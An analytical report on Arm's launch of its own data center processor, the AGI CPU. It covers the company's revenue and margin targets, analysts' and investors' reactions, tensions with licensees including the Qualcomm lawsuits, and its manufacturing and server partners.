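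Ross Seymore, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, asked how Arm could be confident that its chip would not replace chips from licensees such as Nvidia. Child did not expect the chips to displace the licensing business, but said that a switch would be good for profit. By his numbers, a customer who buys a finished chip instead of paying for a subsystem raises Arm's gross profit from $100 to about $400, even at the first generation's margin. The gain would disappear if competing with licensees lost Arm the royalties on more than four subsystem-based chips for every chip it sold.

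### A fortyfold increase in the market

Child also said that selling chips would raise Arm's annual opportunity in data center CPUs from $2.4 billion to more than $100 billion.

| What Arm counts | Fiscal year | Value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties on CPUs that hyperscalers design themselves | FY2026 | $2.4 billion | |
| Full value of those CPUs | FY2026 | $24 billion | 10 times |
| CPUs for all data center companies | FY2026 | $50 billion | 2.1 times |
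| CPUs for all data center companies | FY2031 | Over $100 billion | 2 times |

The $2.4 billion is an upper limit, reached only if all of the hyperscalers' CPUs use Arm's designs and Arm collects a 10 percent royalty on each.

Most of the fortyfold increase in Arm's opportunity comes from counting the whole price of a chip instead of Arm's royalty on it. Growth in demand for CPUs accounts for only a doubling, or about 15 percent a year. Arm has to pay suppliers about half of the chip's price, so the opportunity measured in gross profit grows about 21-fold.

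Arm is also unlikely to win much of the $24 billion, since the hyperscalers already have those CPUs and Child said Arm would not force any customer to change. He acknowledged that Arm would not capture all of the $100 billion with chips, because it will keep licensing designs to companies in the same market.

The more promising part is the $26 billion spent by other buyers, such as smaller cloud companies, telecom carriers and large businesses. Awad told investors that none of the large businesses make their own chips. But many of them have old software written for x86, and Haas said this is why Arm does not serve large parts of that market.

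The forecast of $100 billion surprised people in March, when most estimates for those years were $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Haas. By July it looked low, because AMD had told investors that the market would reach $220 billion by the end of the decade. AMD also sells CPUs, so it has the same reason as Arm to be optimistic. Arm kept its $15 billion target, although Child said its internal targets were higher. In a $220 billion market, Arm would need a 7 percent share to reach $15 billion, instead of 15 percent.

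### The targets for FY2031

Child gave separate targets for licensing and for chips. The combined margins in the table follow from his figures.

| | Licences and royalties | Chips | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | About $15 billion | About $25 billion |
| Gross margin | 99% | At least 50% | About 70% |
| Operating margin | Over 65% | Over 30% | About 44% |
| Operating profit | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11 billion |
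| Earnings per share | About $6 | About $3 | Over $9 |

Ian Thornton, a vice president of investor relations at Arm, gave the split in earnings per share when he took investors' questions six days after the launch (SoftBank Group's *Arm Business Briefing Q&A*, 2026). Chips would bring in 60 percent of the revenue but only a third of the earnings. At Child's minimum margins, chips would account for 41 percent of operating profit, so Thornton may have rounded his figures or assumed a higher margin for licensing.

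Analysts expected Arm to earn $1.75 a share in FY2026, so $9 would be about five times as much. Both figures are adjusted to exclude some costs.

The licensing target is the less ambitious of the two. Revenue would have to double from $4.92 billion in five years, growing by about 15 percent a year. Child expected royalties to grow by 20 percent a year, from $2.6 billion to $6.5 billion. Licences and services would then have to supply the other $3.5 billion, which would require growth of just under 9 percent a year. Royalties had grown by about 14 percent a year over the previous five years and by more than 20 percent in the latest two. At 14 percent, they would reach only $5 billion, which is $1.5 billion less than Child expected, and royalties are almost pure profit.

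Child supported the royalty forecast by pointing to contracts that already fix the rate for about 70 percent of the royalties Arm forecasts for FY2027 to FY2031, and for about 60 percent of those in FY2031 itself. Briefing.com's *Arm Holdings strategic pivot to in-house silicon triggers massive re-rating* (2026) overstates this by describing the revenue as "already secured". The contracts protect Arm from customers who want to bargain over the rate, but they don't guarantee sales. If a phone maker that pays a fixed percentage sells half as many phones, Arm gets half the royalty.

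Child said that Arm already employed most of the engineers it needs and that operating costs would grow by about 15 percent a year. At that rate, costs would double by FY2031, while revenue would grow fivefold. Thornton concluded that almost any gross profit from chips would raise earnings straight away. That is true compared with FY2026, but the cost of the people Arm had hired to make chips had already lowered that year's earnings. A fair test of whether the project is profitable would include that earlier spending.

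Because of fixed costs, a revenue shortfall would also reduce profit by a larger percentage than revenue. A 50 percent gross margin and a 30 percent operating margin imply about $3 billion of operating expenses for the chip business in FY2031. If chip revenue reached $8 billion instead of $15 billion and Arm still spent that $3 billion, operating profit from chips would be $1 billion instead of $4.5 billion. Arm would presumably cut some of this spending, but probably not all, since engineers have to start work on a processor years before it goes on sale.

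### From $1 billion to $15 billion in three years

Arm did not publish chip revenue for the years in between. The text of its slides still contains a drafting note to fade out the tops of the columns so that readers could not tell what the columns represented, except in FY2031.

Andrew Gardiner, an analyst at Citi, asked Child about the missing years. Child said that Arm could see about $1 billion of revenue in FY2028 and expected it to roughly double the next year, and then double again. Growth in the year after that might be "slightly more than double". Three doublings would turn $1 billion into $8 billion, so to reach $15 billion Arm would need to multiply its chip revenue by almost 2.5 in each of those three years.

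| Path, in billions of dollars | FY2028 | FY2029 | FY2030 | FY2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year from $1 billion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Equal growth to $15 billion | 1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Doubling twice, then reaching the target | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Doubling every year from $1.9 billion | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 |

If revenue doubles only twice, it has to grow 3.75-fold in the final year, which is far more than slightly above double. Child was answering without notes and may have been speaking loosely. He may also have expected more than $1 billion in FY2028. Three doublings are enough if revenue starts at $1.9 billion, and by November Arm was confident of up to $2 billion over FY2027 and FY2028 combined, according to Quartr's *Arm Q2 2027 earnings summary*.

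The figures also fit together if the number of chips sold, rather than revenue, doubles every year. If Arm sold 500,000 chips at $2,000 each in FY2028 and the price doubled by FY2031, it would then sell four million chips at $4,000 each, worth $16 billion. Child named higher prices as one reason for the growth, but he was talking about revenue when he spoke of doubling.

Thornton said growth should be fastest at the end of the five years because Arm expects to be selling three generations of the chip by FY2031, with the third going into high volume while customers still buy the first two. Reuters' *Arm unveils new AI chip, expects it to add billions in annual* (2026) reported a consistent schedule, with new designs planned every 12 to 18 months. Most of the $15 billion therefore depends on processors that did not exist in March 2026.

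An investor asked Thornton whether Meta and OpenAI had made firm commitments. He called the contracts confidential and said Arm was "as confident as you can be" about revenue that far ahead. He added that Haas saw several ways to reach $15 billion with existing customers alone, but that a war or a credit crisis could lower the figure.

### How many chips that means

At the investor session, Mehdi Hosseini, an analyst at Susquehanna, asked what chip price Arm had assumed. Henry replied that prices would vary by customer and volume, and gave the price of comparable x86 chips, roughly $2,000, only as a guide.

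Henry also expected later generations to cost more. In Arm's edited transcript, he describes prices rising "by $50, maybe $75, maybe even double". The unedited version, also published by Arm, has no dollar signs, and he almost certainly meant 50 or 75 percent, because a $50 increase on a $2,000 chip would be too small to mention alongside a doubling.

The table converts revenue into chips at those prices. Arm has not published its own prices or volumes, so the results are only illustrative.

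| Average price | Chips needed for $8 billion | Chips needed for $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 4 million | 7.5 million |
| $3,000 (50% higher) | 2.7 million | 5 million |
| $3,500 (75% higher) | 2.3 million | 4.3 million |
| $4,000 (double) | 2 million | 3.8 million |

At 136 cores each, 7.5 million chips would contain about a billion cores. If Arm doubled the number of cores per chip and doubled the price accordingly, the total number of cores would stay about the same. Arm would have to sell almost as many cores in one year as all its Neoverse licensees had delivered to data centers by March 2026.

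Whether that is realistic depends heavily on Haas's forecast of 120 million cores per gigawatt. If he is right, a billion cores would equip about 8.5 gigawatts of new AI data centers. If data centers still need only 30 million cores per gigawatt, Arm would have to equip 34 gigawatts in a year. Some of the chips will go into ordinary servers, which lowers both figures.

An investor attempted a similar calculation, asking Thornton how many CPUs Arm had assumed for the $15 billion target. Thornton would not give a number, explaining that the price depends on the volume and that Arm could reach the target with a few large customers or many smaller ones. The mix would also affect profit, since large customers usually negotiate lower prices.

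### The share price on 24 and 25 March

Arm's shares jumped when it announced the chip on 24 March but were down 1.5 percent by mid-afternoon, Reuters reported. They closed at $134.96, according to RTTNews' *Arm Holdings Shares Surge 16%*. After Arm published its sales targets, the shares rose as much as 7.8 percent in late trading. Investors had been reading about an Arm chip for more than a year, so the $15 billion target was probably bigger news to them than the processor.

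The next day the shares closed 16.4 percent higher, at about $157. Reuters' *Wall Street advances as investors bet on Mideast de-escalation* (2026) and AP's *Stocks rise and oil prices ease as Wall Street keeps yo-yoing because* (2026) both report the 16.4 percent gain. Other reports give different figures because they were written earlier in the day. Climateer Investing's *Arm jumps 13% in premarket after saying first in-house chip set to* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, gives the rise before the market opened. Horner's *Arm Stock Gaps Higher After Unveiling First In-House Chip* (2026) reports a 15.8 percent gain at 10:25 in the morning, and Ajmera's *Arm shares rally as new AI chip to drive billions in annual* (2026) reports a 20 percent gain, to $162.10, later that morning.

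The wider market explains little of the jump in Arm's share price. The S&P 500 rose 0.5 percent that day, and the Philadelphia index of chip stocks rose 1.2 percent. But AMD and Intel both gained more than 7 percent. Investors seem to have taken Arm's forecast as good news for anyone who sells CPUs. If they had thought that Arm would take its $15 billion mainly from AMD and Intel, those companies' shares should have fallen.

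SoftBank's shares rose 8.6 percent in Tokyo. King pointed out that SoftBank relies on the value of its Arm stake to finance its investments in OpenAI and data centers, so it benefits from a higher Arm share price long before Arm sells many chips.

### What analysts made of the plan

Several analysts became more positive. Raymond James upgraded Arm's shares to "outperform", and Barclays raised its price target from $165 to $200. According to Shekhawat (2026), in *Why Did Arm Stock Close 16% Higher Today?*, RBC Capital thought the chips would complement the licensing business. Citi approved of Arm making a complete processor instead of starting with a single chiplet, and said that agents were increasing the need for CPUs. HSBC expected server CPUs to overtake smartphones as Arm's main source of revenue in FY2029. Child expected data centers and networking to pass phones and other consumer devices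 a year later, in FY2030, though his categories were broader than HSBC's.

Nine of the 30 analysts Horner counted still rated Arm's shares "hold" or worse, and the average price target of $155.68 was slightly below the price that morning. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, asked Haas what would stop hyperscalers from buying Arm's chips for a while and then designing their own, as others had done. Haas answered that they could not design a chip for every purpose and that the market was large enough for both. His answer leaves open whether Meta will still need Arm's chips in FY2031, when the target is highest.

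The lower gross margin was another concern. In FY2028, $1 billion of chip revenue at a 40 percent margin would reduce Arm's overall gross margin from 98 percent to about 90 percent, if licensing grows by 15 percent a year. By FY2031 it would be about 70 percent, slightly below Nvidia's, which King put in the mid-70s. Arm would make more money in total, but each additional dollar of sales would add less to profit, so investors might value it at a lower multiple of earnings. Thornton conceded the lower margin and said Arm would publish enough information for investors to value the two businesses separately. Arm plans to report chip revenue on its own line once it reaches 10 percent of the total, which Child expected in FY2028.

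Arm's shares were already expensive before the jump, at 63 times the earnings analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with 27 times for AMD. If Arm is on course to earn $9 a share in FY2031 and its shares trade at AMD's multiple of 27 just before that year begins, they would be worth about $240, a return of about 11 percent a year on the closing price of 25 March. With only the $6 from licensing, they would be worth $160, and someone who bought at that close would have gained almost nothing in four years.

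After Arm's results in May, Bank of America modelled a market share of 5 to 7 percent for Arm by FY2031, well below the 15 percent Arm was aiming for, according to TechDefused's *Arm's record quarter exposes the tension at the heart of its AI*. The bank expected stronger competition from AMD and Intel and more Arm-based chips from the hyperscalers. It also thought customers with several suppliers could hold down Arm's prices. In a $100 billion market, a share of 5 to 7 percent would bring Arm $5 billion to $7 billion. If AMD's market estimate of $220 billion is right, the same share would be worth $11 billion to $15 billion, and Arm could reach its target even with the share the bank expects.

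## Competing with the companies that license Arm's designs

Several of Arm's licensees are also its rivals for data center customers. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have Arm-based server CPUs, and Qualcomm has announced one. They pay Arm for the right to make these chips, and they tell Arm about their plans years in advance. Since March 2026, Arm has had its own processor to offer some of the same buyers.

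Futurum's *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* describes this as a position no other company can copy, because Arm earns money whether a customer picks the AGI CPU or a licensee's chip. But by Child's figures, Arm's gross profit on a chip it sells itself is about four times the royalty on one that a licensee builds from a subsystem. Licensees therefore have reason to ask whether Arm will treat them as well as it treats its own chip team.

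### What licensees could lose

A licensee that gets a new core design late will probably also be late with its chip. At the launch-day press session, Stephen Nellis of Reuters asked whether Arm's own chip designers would get new designs at the same time as customers. According to Arm's transcript, Haas said they would, and that nobody inside the company would get anything sooner. Long-term agreements commit Arm to a detailed schedule, from early test versions to production-ready designs.

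Nellis had also asked what would happen when Arm's chip team learned something while turning a design into a processor. The team might find a way to run the cores faster, for example, or a fault that earlier tests had missed. Haas did not say whether Arm would share this with licensees. If it does not, Arm's team could have an advantage even if licensees receive the designs at the same time.

The first AGI CPU shows little sign that Arm favored itself over its licensees. Arm released its V3 subsystem in February 2024, and by July 2026 Microsoft was renting out servers with the same cores, months before Arm's first commercial deliveries. Arm also offered licensees the newer N4 subsystem before announcing any chip of its own that uses it. The second generation will be a better test, because Arm chose an established design for the first partly to finish it quickly.

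Licensees also have to worry about their secrets, because Arm knows what they plan to make and a good deal about what their customers want. Haas told investors that Arm often discusses its plans with companies that don't buy from it directly, such as Meta and SAP, and that the Meta chip grew out of such talks, according to Arm's transcript. Qualcomm can also ask Meta what it needs, but unlike Arm, it can't see what Nvidia and Amazon are planning. Nobody has shown that Arm used a licensee's confidential plans to design or sell the AGI CPU, though a licensee would find that hard to prove because the same people at Arm's head office oversee both the licensing and chip businesses.

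Arm also sets one of its competitors' costs. Suppose Arm and a licensee sell similar chips for $1,000 each, and each chip costs $500 to manufacture. The licensee pays a 10% royalty, or $100, for the subsystem and keeps $400, while Arm keeps $500. If Arm cuts its price to $900 and the licensee has to match it, Arm keeps $400 and the licensee keeps $310.

Arm does not have this advantage yet. It expects a gross margin of about 40 percent on the first generation, so it would keep about $400 on a $1,000 chip, the same as the licensee. Many licensees also have contracts that fix their royalty rates for years, so Arm can't just raise them. The danger is greater for a company whose contract is about to expire or that wants a new design its contract doesn't cover.

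### Arm's answers at the launch

Haas told journalists that Arm was "not really too worried" about competing with customers, because the market was very large and Meta had found it underserved. He said Arm might ask every customer to buy the AGI CPU, "but if they don't, that's okay". Customers could still license a subsystem or separate core designs. Awad said one company could use all three for different jobs and run the same software on them.

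Investors had raised the same objection with Haas when Arm introduced compute subsystems, asking whether Arm would be competing with its customers and whether people would hate it. Arm has since found customers for subsystems in servers, phones and cars. But a subsystem only replaces engineering work that the licensee would otherwise do itself. The licensee still sells the finished chip, and it could lose that sale to the AGI CPU.

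At the investor session, Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked what advantage the AGI CPU had over other Arm-based processors, such as Nvidia's. Awad answered that companies design their own CPUs to gain an advantage in a particular system. Nvidia's Vera, for example, is meant to supply data to Nvidia's accelerators. The AGI CPU is not tied to any one accelerator or system, so Awad expected it to suit buyers who want an efficient general-purpose chip.

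Haas thought the concern about Nvidia showed how large the market was. He said analysts were discussing a conflict between two products that had not existed a month earlier. He was exaggerating, since Meta was already deploying Nvidia's older Grace CPU without Nvidia accelerators, but neither Arm nor Nvidia had much of a standalone CPU business to lose. They could still compete for the same orders, even in a growing market.

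Sur of J.P. Morgan made the strongest challenge, arguing that seven other companies with Arm-based processors could already cover the whole market. Haas pointed to head nodes and network equipment. He also said that Arm-based chips would take business from x86 as electricity became scarcer, which would leave more room for all of these companies. Awad added that only the AGI CPU let companies run their Neoverse cloud software in their own data centers.

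Awad's claim is too strong. Nvidia's Grace also has Neoverse cores, and Meta runs it in its own data centers. Vera has Nvidia's own Olympus cores but uses the same instruction set. A company might have to tune its software for Vera, but it would not have to convert the software as it would when moving from x86.

Arm's argument about buyers who won't design a chip is convincing for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which make CPUs mainly for their own data centers and lose little if SAP buys a processor from Arm. It is much less convincing for Nvidia and Qualcomm, because they want to sell to the companies that won't design a chip.

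A reporter from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* asked whether smaller licensees such as MediaTek and Novatek would become Arm's competitors. Awad didn't think so. He saw no overlap "right now" because many of them were working on chiplets to go with accelerators, or on smaller processors for networks and sites outside large data centers.

Arm has not ruled out making chips for other markets. Kevin Cassidy, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, asked why Arm shouldn't also make chips for personal devices if making them for data centers was a good idea. "Could be a good idea," Haas replied, adding that Arm had nothing to announce. MediaTek and Qualcomm depend far more on phone chips than on server chips, so a move into personal devices would threaten them more than the AGI CPU does.

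### What the supporting statements are worth

More than 50 companies supported the launch, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. When journalists asked about competition, Haas cited these four companies' comments as evidence that there was room for everyone. But none of the four was among the nine customers Arm named.

At the press session, Ian King of Bloomberg pointed out that some of the companies in Arm's video were committed to making CPUs that overlapped with the one Arm wanted to sell them. Awad conceded that many would keep making their own processors and might use the AGI CPU "for certain areas or not".

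These companies have good reason to support Arm even if they don't buy the chip. If more businesses run Arm servers, software developers will put more effort into Arm versions of their programs, which will also run on Graviton, Axion, Cobalt and Vera. In an interview excerpted in Wccftech's *ARM’s CEO Rene Haas Says the ‘AGI CPU’ Will Bite Into the*, Haas said that having both Vera and the AGI CPU on the market was good for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and "not great for Intel and AMD".

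All four companies also need Arm's cooperation for their next processors, and quarreling publicly over a launch they couldn't stop would gain them nothing. Their statements are therefore good evidence that they want Arm's architecture to succeed, but weak evidence that they are happy to have Arm as a competitor.

### Five rivals from Arm's own licensees

Customers can't buy all of these processors in the same way, which determines how directly each competes with the AGI CPU.

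| Processor | Who can use it, and how | Where it competes with the AGI CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | Data center operators can buy it with Nvidia's accelerators or by itself | Racks of CPUs for agents |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly C1000 | Data center operators, once Qualcomm starts selling it | AI data centers |
| Amazon Graviton5 | Customers rent it in Amazon's cloud | Agents and general computing, for companies willing to rent |
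| Google Axion | Customers rent it in Google's cloud; Google also uses it with its TPU accelerators | General computing, for companies willing to rent |
| Microsoft Cobalt 200 | Customers rent it in Microsoft's cloud | General computing, for companies willing to rent |

Nvidia's Vera is the most immediate threat to the AGI CPU. Haas said on Arm's July 2026 earnings call that Nvidia had started producing it. Meta may install Vera on a large scale in the same year as the AGI CPU. The two chips compete less in head nodes, where the choice of CPU usually depends on whose accelerators the customer buys.

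Qualcomm is further behind, since on the July call Haas described only plans to enter the market with Dragonfly. But Qualcomm has long sold finished chips, and it was discussing a data center CPU with Meta before Arm announced the AGI CPU. If Dragonfly is competitive, companies that want an Arm-based CPU to use with accelerators from several suppliers will have another choice.

The Japanese company Fujitsu is also developing an Arm-based processor, called Monaka, for AI and scientific computing. Arm presents Monaka and Vera as examples of how its licensing model lets companies design their own hardware and still use existing Arm software.

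Microsoft's Cobalt 200 is technically the closest to Arm's chip, with nearly as many of the same V3 cores. But a company that needs to keep its data in its own building can't buy one.

So far, licensees' business has grown alongside Arm's plans for its own processors. Haas said in July that Arm's data center royalties had more than doubled in a year and that licensees had shipped 1.5 billion Neoverse cores, the first billion in six years and the next 500 million in nine months. He also cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that spending on Arm-based servers with accelerators had nearly doubled in two quarters and overtaken spending on x86 ones.

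This supports Arm's view that the market is large, but it doesn't show how licensees will fare against the AGI CPU, because Arm had not begun commercial deliveries. That will become clearer if supply catches up with demand and buyers can choose between several processors in stock.

### The dispute over Nuvia

Qualcomm had been fighting Arm in court for years before Arm announced the AGI CPU. In 2021 Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up that designed CPU cores under its own architecture licence from Arm. Arm sued in 2022, arguing that Qualcomm had no right to keep using Nuvia's designs and should have destroyed them, according to *Qualcomm Wins Decisive Post-Trial Victory in High-Profile Licensing Dispute Against Arm*, an account by Qualcomm's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

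The dispute was about money as well as control. Qualcomm's payment terms replaced Nuvia's after the purchase, as heise's *ARM loses across the board to Qualcomm* explains. If Arm had won, Qualcomm might have had to negotiate a new licence for cores it was already putting into products. In October 2024, two months before the trial, Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's architecture licence.

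In December 2024, a jury found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the work, but it could not agree on whether Nuvia had breached its contract, according to Futurum's *Litigation SITREP*. Qualcomm said the court rejected the remaining claim on 30 September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Says US Court Rejects Arm’s Final Claim in Lawsuit* (2025). Arm said the same day that it would appeal, Reuters reported in *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025).

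The evidence at the trial may have mattered as much as the verdict to other licensees. The court heard about the proposal to Arm's board to make chips, and Qualcomm's managers testified that Arm had withheld information and tried to turn Qualcomm's customers against it, heise reported. Qualcomm was Arm's opponent in the case, but 15 months later Arm did announce a chip, with one of Qualcomm's customers as its lead partner.

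### A two-dollar verdict

Qualcomm brought a separate lawsuit over how Arm had treated it as a licensee. Qualcomm (2025) accused Arm of a pattern of conduct meant to hinder innovation and "better position Arm's own products over its long-standing partners'". It expected a trial in March 2026, the month Arm launched the AGI CPU, but the trial did not start until October.

Part of the case concerned Qualcomm's allegation that Arm had deliberately withheld the Arm Compliance Kit, a collection of tests for checking processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. Qualcomm designs its own cores, so it doesn't need Arm's circuits, but it still has to follow the architecture exactly. Arm sets out the instruction set in a reference manual that engineers use to design CPUs, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained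 in its opinion on the first case. A core that departs slightly from the manual could make a program fail, and Arm supplies the kit to catch such errors.

Qualcomm also said that Arm had damaged talks about a chip deal with Meta by leaking its 2024 threat to cancel the licence. Arm denied breaching the contract and called the harm to Qualcomm's deals speculative, according to Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

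On 13 October 2026 the jury found that Arm had breached the licence and interfered in Qualcomm's relationship with Meta, and awarded Qualcomm $2 (Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*). Arm had breached the licence by failing to provide software patches and tools. Qualcomm received one dollar for each of the two claims, and Arm won the other four, according to Europa Press' *Qualcomm recibirá una indemnización de dos dólares tras ganar una nueva demanda* (2026).

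Both companies declared victory. Arm said the jury had confirmed that it acted in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that it intentionally interfered with a customer's business. Qualcomm called the result a win for competition, but the small award suggests Qualcomm failed to convince the jury of any measurable loss.

The jury's finding about Meta matters most for the AGI CPU. According to Janardhan, Arm was already talking to Meta about a processor when its threat to Qualcomm became public in October 2024. The verdict doesn't establish that Arm wanted the business for itself. Meta also uses Qualcomm's chips in its headsets, so the delayed deal may not have involved data centers. Still, other licensees now know that a jury found Arm had interfered with a customer's sales.

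The judge, Maryellen Noreika, was left to decide two larger questions. One was whether Qualcomm could stop paying royalties for up to five years. The licence includes that remedy, but Arm says it doesn't apply. Europa Press reported that the jury would decide this question, but Tom's Hardware and Reuters said the judge would. Reuters said the payments could total billions of dollars. If they came to $2 billion over the five years, Arm would lose $400 million a year, or about 15 percent of its FY2026 royalties.

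The other question was whether Arm had negotiated in good faith over the next version of its technology. Qualcomm's agreement runs through 2033, but Qualcomm will need newer versions of the architecture to keep its processors competitive, as every licensee eventually does. A ruling against Arm could make it harder for the company to delay or overprice a new licence for a competitor, though how much it helped other licensees would depend on the wording of their contracts.

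### Complaints to competition authorities

Qualcomm has also complained about Arm to competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and South Korea. In the October case, Arm argued that Qualcomm couldn't claim damages for a leak because Qualcomm had itself leaked confidential details of investigations involving Arm to the media. An investigation doesn't establish that Arm broke the law, and Qualcomm has an interest in encouraging one.

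These authorities could do more for other licensees than the Delaware court can, because Noreika has to decide what Arm owes Qualcomm under one contract. A competition authority could examine whether Arm favors its own products through its control of an instruction set that almost every phone depends on. If it found a violation, it might require Arm to prevent its chip team from seeing licensees' plans, or to give everyone the same tools at the same time. Haas has already promised equal delivery dates, but an outside authority could check whether Arm keeps that promise.

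A case about data center CPUs alone would be harder to make, because Arm had made no commercial deliveries by November 2026 and its customers can also buy from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The complaint about the licences is stronger, because a chip designer that depends on Arm's architecture has few alternatives.

### RISC-V as a way out

The main alternative to Arm is RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying a licence fee. A licensee that switched would no longer owe Arm royalties or have to share its plans with a competitor. But it would still have to design its own cores or license them from someone else, and make sure its customers' software ran on them.

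Most RISC-V chips lack the complex internal designs that make the best Arm and x86 cores fast, according to TechCentral.ie's *Arm to compete with customers after launching AI chip*. The article describes this problem as solvable, but predicts that cheap x86 CPUs and Nvidia's accelerators will fill the gap in the meantime. Those alternatives help companies that buy processors more than they help Arm's licensees. Qualcomm, for example, can't respond to a dispute with Arm by making x86 chips, because Intel and AMD control that architecture.

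Whether a company would save money by switching away from Arm depends mostly on its size. A company that sells two million $1,000 chips a year and pays Arm 5 percent would save $100 million annually. Arm spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single smartphone subsystem, so the company might need several years of savings to pay for a comparable design, and it would have to keep spending on new ones. Qualcomm is more likely to switch than a company that relies on Arm for cores, because it already employs people who design them. In December 2025 it bought Ventana Micro Systems, a designer of RISC-V server cores.

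Software may become less of an obstacle. The language models that help convert programs from x86 to Arm could also help convert them from Arm to RISC-V, though developers would still have to test and maintain another version. Switching would be harder for phone makers than for hyperscalers, which control much of their own software, because phones have to run apps from many thousands of developers.

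Arm depends heavily on a few of its licensees, but they were not leaving in 2026, so TechCentral.ie goes too far in writing that "Arm needs its licensees more than its licensees need Arm". Child said in July that several existing customers had renewed long-term licences, and that some of the largest hyperscalers and phone makers had secured access to Arm's future designs. The yearly value of Arm's licence contracts rose 13 percent from a year earlier. Some of these customers may have signed because they trusted Arm, and others because RISC-V was not ready. A credible RISC-V project would help the second group bargain over their next licence renewal, even if it never produced a server chip.

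## Who makes the chip and the servers

Arm owns no factories, so other companies manufacture the AGI CPU. TSMC prints the chiplets on silicon wafers. TSMC or a packaging company then cuts up the wafers and mounts two working chiplets on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects them to the larger board in a server. The finished processor has to pass tests before Arm can sell it. Hayes told investors in March that Arm had long-standing partners for all these stages, but he and Haas named only TSMC.

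According to Arm's transcript, Haas said at the same session that Arm had told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, about the project very early, partly to secure its supply. TSMC had made chips with Arm's designs for decades, but Arm's licensees placed those orders. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion*, that Arm is now competing directly for factory capacity. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia and AMD. When wafers are scarce, Arm's orders may leave fewer for its licensees, and Arm would lose the royalties on the chips they couldn't make.

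### The outside design company

Arm also had help from a company that specializes in custom chips, known as ASICs. Such companies typically lay out the circuits on the silicon and prepare the plans for the foundry. Many also manage the manufacturing and charge a markup on every chip. Arm told analysts about this help in July but did not name the company or describe the contract.

Arm hopes to raise its gross margin from about 40 percent to 50 percent by taking over this work. On a $2,000 chip, that means cutting the production cost from $1,200 to $1,000. If Arm sold 500,000 chips a year, it would save $100 million a year.

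Arm would have to spend some of that saving on its own engineers. Their salaries count as research and development, which gross margin excludes, whereas a markup on each chip lowers gross margin. If Arm spent $60 million a year on engineers to save the $100 million, its operating profit would rise by only $40 million. Using its own engineers becomes more attractive as sales grow, because the total markup would increase with every chip sold while the engineering cost would stay mostly the same.

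### Four server makers

Arm named four server makers at the launch: Supermicro, Lenovo, ASRock Rack and Quanta Computer. Arm needs them because most businesses buy complete servers and Arm has no service staff to repair machines in customers' data centers.

Arm's *The compute platform for the agentic era*, a page for an industry summit in October 2026, lists six commercial servers. Four come from Supermicro, one from Lenovo and one from ASRock Rack. Lenovo's is a conventional server for cloud companies, while ASRock Rack's holds two separate computers and fits the racks that hyperscalers use. Quanta has no system on the list. It builds many servers to order for large data center operators, so it may be working on machines that it sells only to them.

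Supermicro's schedule shows how long it takes to go from a working processor to a server in production. Ramachandran's *Supermicro and Arm advance compute for the agentic AI era* gives the following dates, which the company planned when it announced the servers at the Computex trade show.

| Supermicro system | Processors | Samples | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server for up to eight accelerator cards | 2 | July–September 2026 | January–March 2027 |
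| General-purpose server | 2 | July–September 2026 | January–March 2027 |
| Short server for cramped sites | 1 | October–December 2026 | January–March 2027 |
| Liquid-cooled servers for standard and wide open racks | 8 | January–March 2027 | April–June 2027 |

The accelerator server probably needs two CPUs as much for their PCIe lanes as for their cores. Eight accelerators at full width use 128 lanes, and one AGI CPU has only 96.

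Some accelerator makers are also designing servers around the chip. Rebellions combines the AGI CPU with its Rebel100 accelerators in a system called RebelServer. FuriosaAI, another South Korean company, demonstrated the chip with its RNGD accelerators. In FuriosaAI's design, the server's ordinary memory can also hold some of the long context an agent builds up as it works.

Verda plans to use AGI CPUs alongside Nvidia's GB300, according to Futurum's *Arm AGI CPU Goes to Market via Supermicro and Verda*. The GB300 already includes an Nvidia Grace CPU, so Verda will probably put Arm's chips in separate servers, where they can run agents' tools while Grace remains the head node.

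### Designs that anyone can build

Arm has produced two working reference designs that can save server makers months if they start from them. One is a thin blade for open racks, which are wider than ordinary ones. It holds two independent computers, each with one AGI CPU and its own memory. The other is a two-processor server for the 19-inch racks found in most business data centers, including those of companies that have only bought x86 servers.

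Awad wrote in March that Arm would contribute the blade design and its firmware to the Open Compute Project. The blade follows the DC-MHS standard, which divides a server into boards with agreed sizes and connectors, so a manufacturer can change one board without redesigning the others. Axiado is adapting its standard security and management cards to work with the AGI CPU.

Arm also promised to share diagnostic and testing tools that work on all Arm-based systems. Licensees could use them on servers with their own processors, so Arm would be helping some of its new competitors, though it would still earn a royalty on their chips.

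Meta's contribution is a rack design called Yosemite YV5, which Arm and Meta presented at the Open Compute Project's summit in San Jose. In a post on 15 October, Arm (2026) cited the rack design and the reference server as hardware that other companies could reuse. The post also mentions "production systems" at the summit, but Supermicro's schedule has none of its own AGI CPU servers entering production before January 2027.

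### The rack arithmetic

Arm's air-cooled rack holds 60 of its 136-core chips, two on each of 30 blades. Supermicro's largest rack can fit 336 chips because it uses liquid cooling, which removes heat more effectively than air.

| | Air-cooled rack | Liquid-cooled wide rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 60 | 336 |
| Cores | 8,160 | 45,696 |
| Power for processors, at 300 watts each | 18 kW | 100.8 kW |
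| Rated power of the rack | 36 kW | 200 kW |
| Processors' share of rated power | 50% | 50% |
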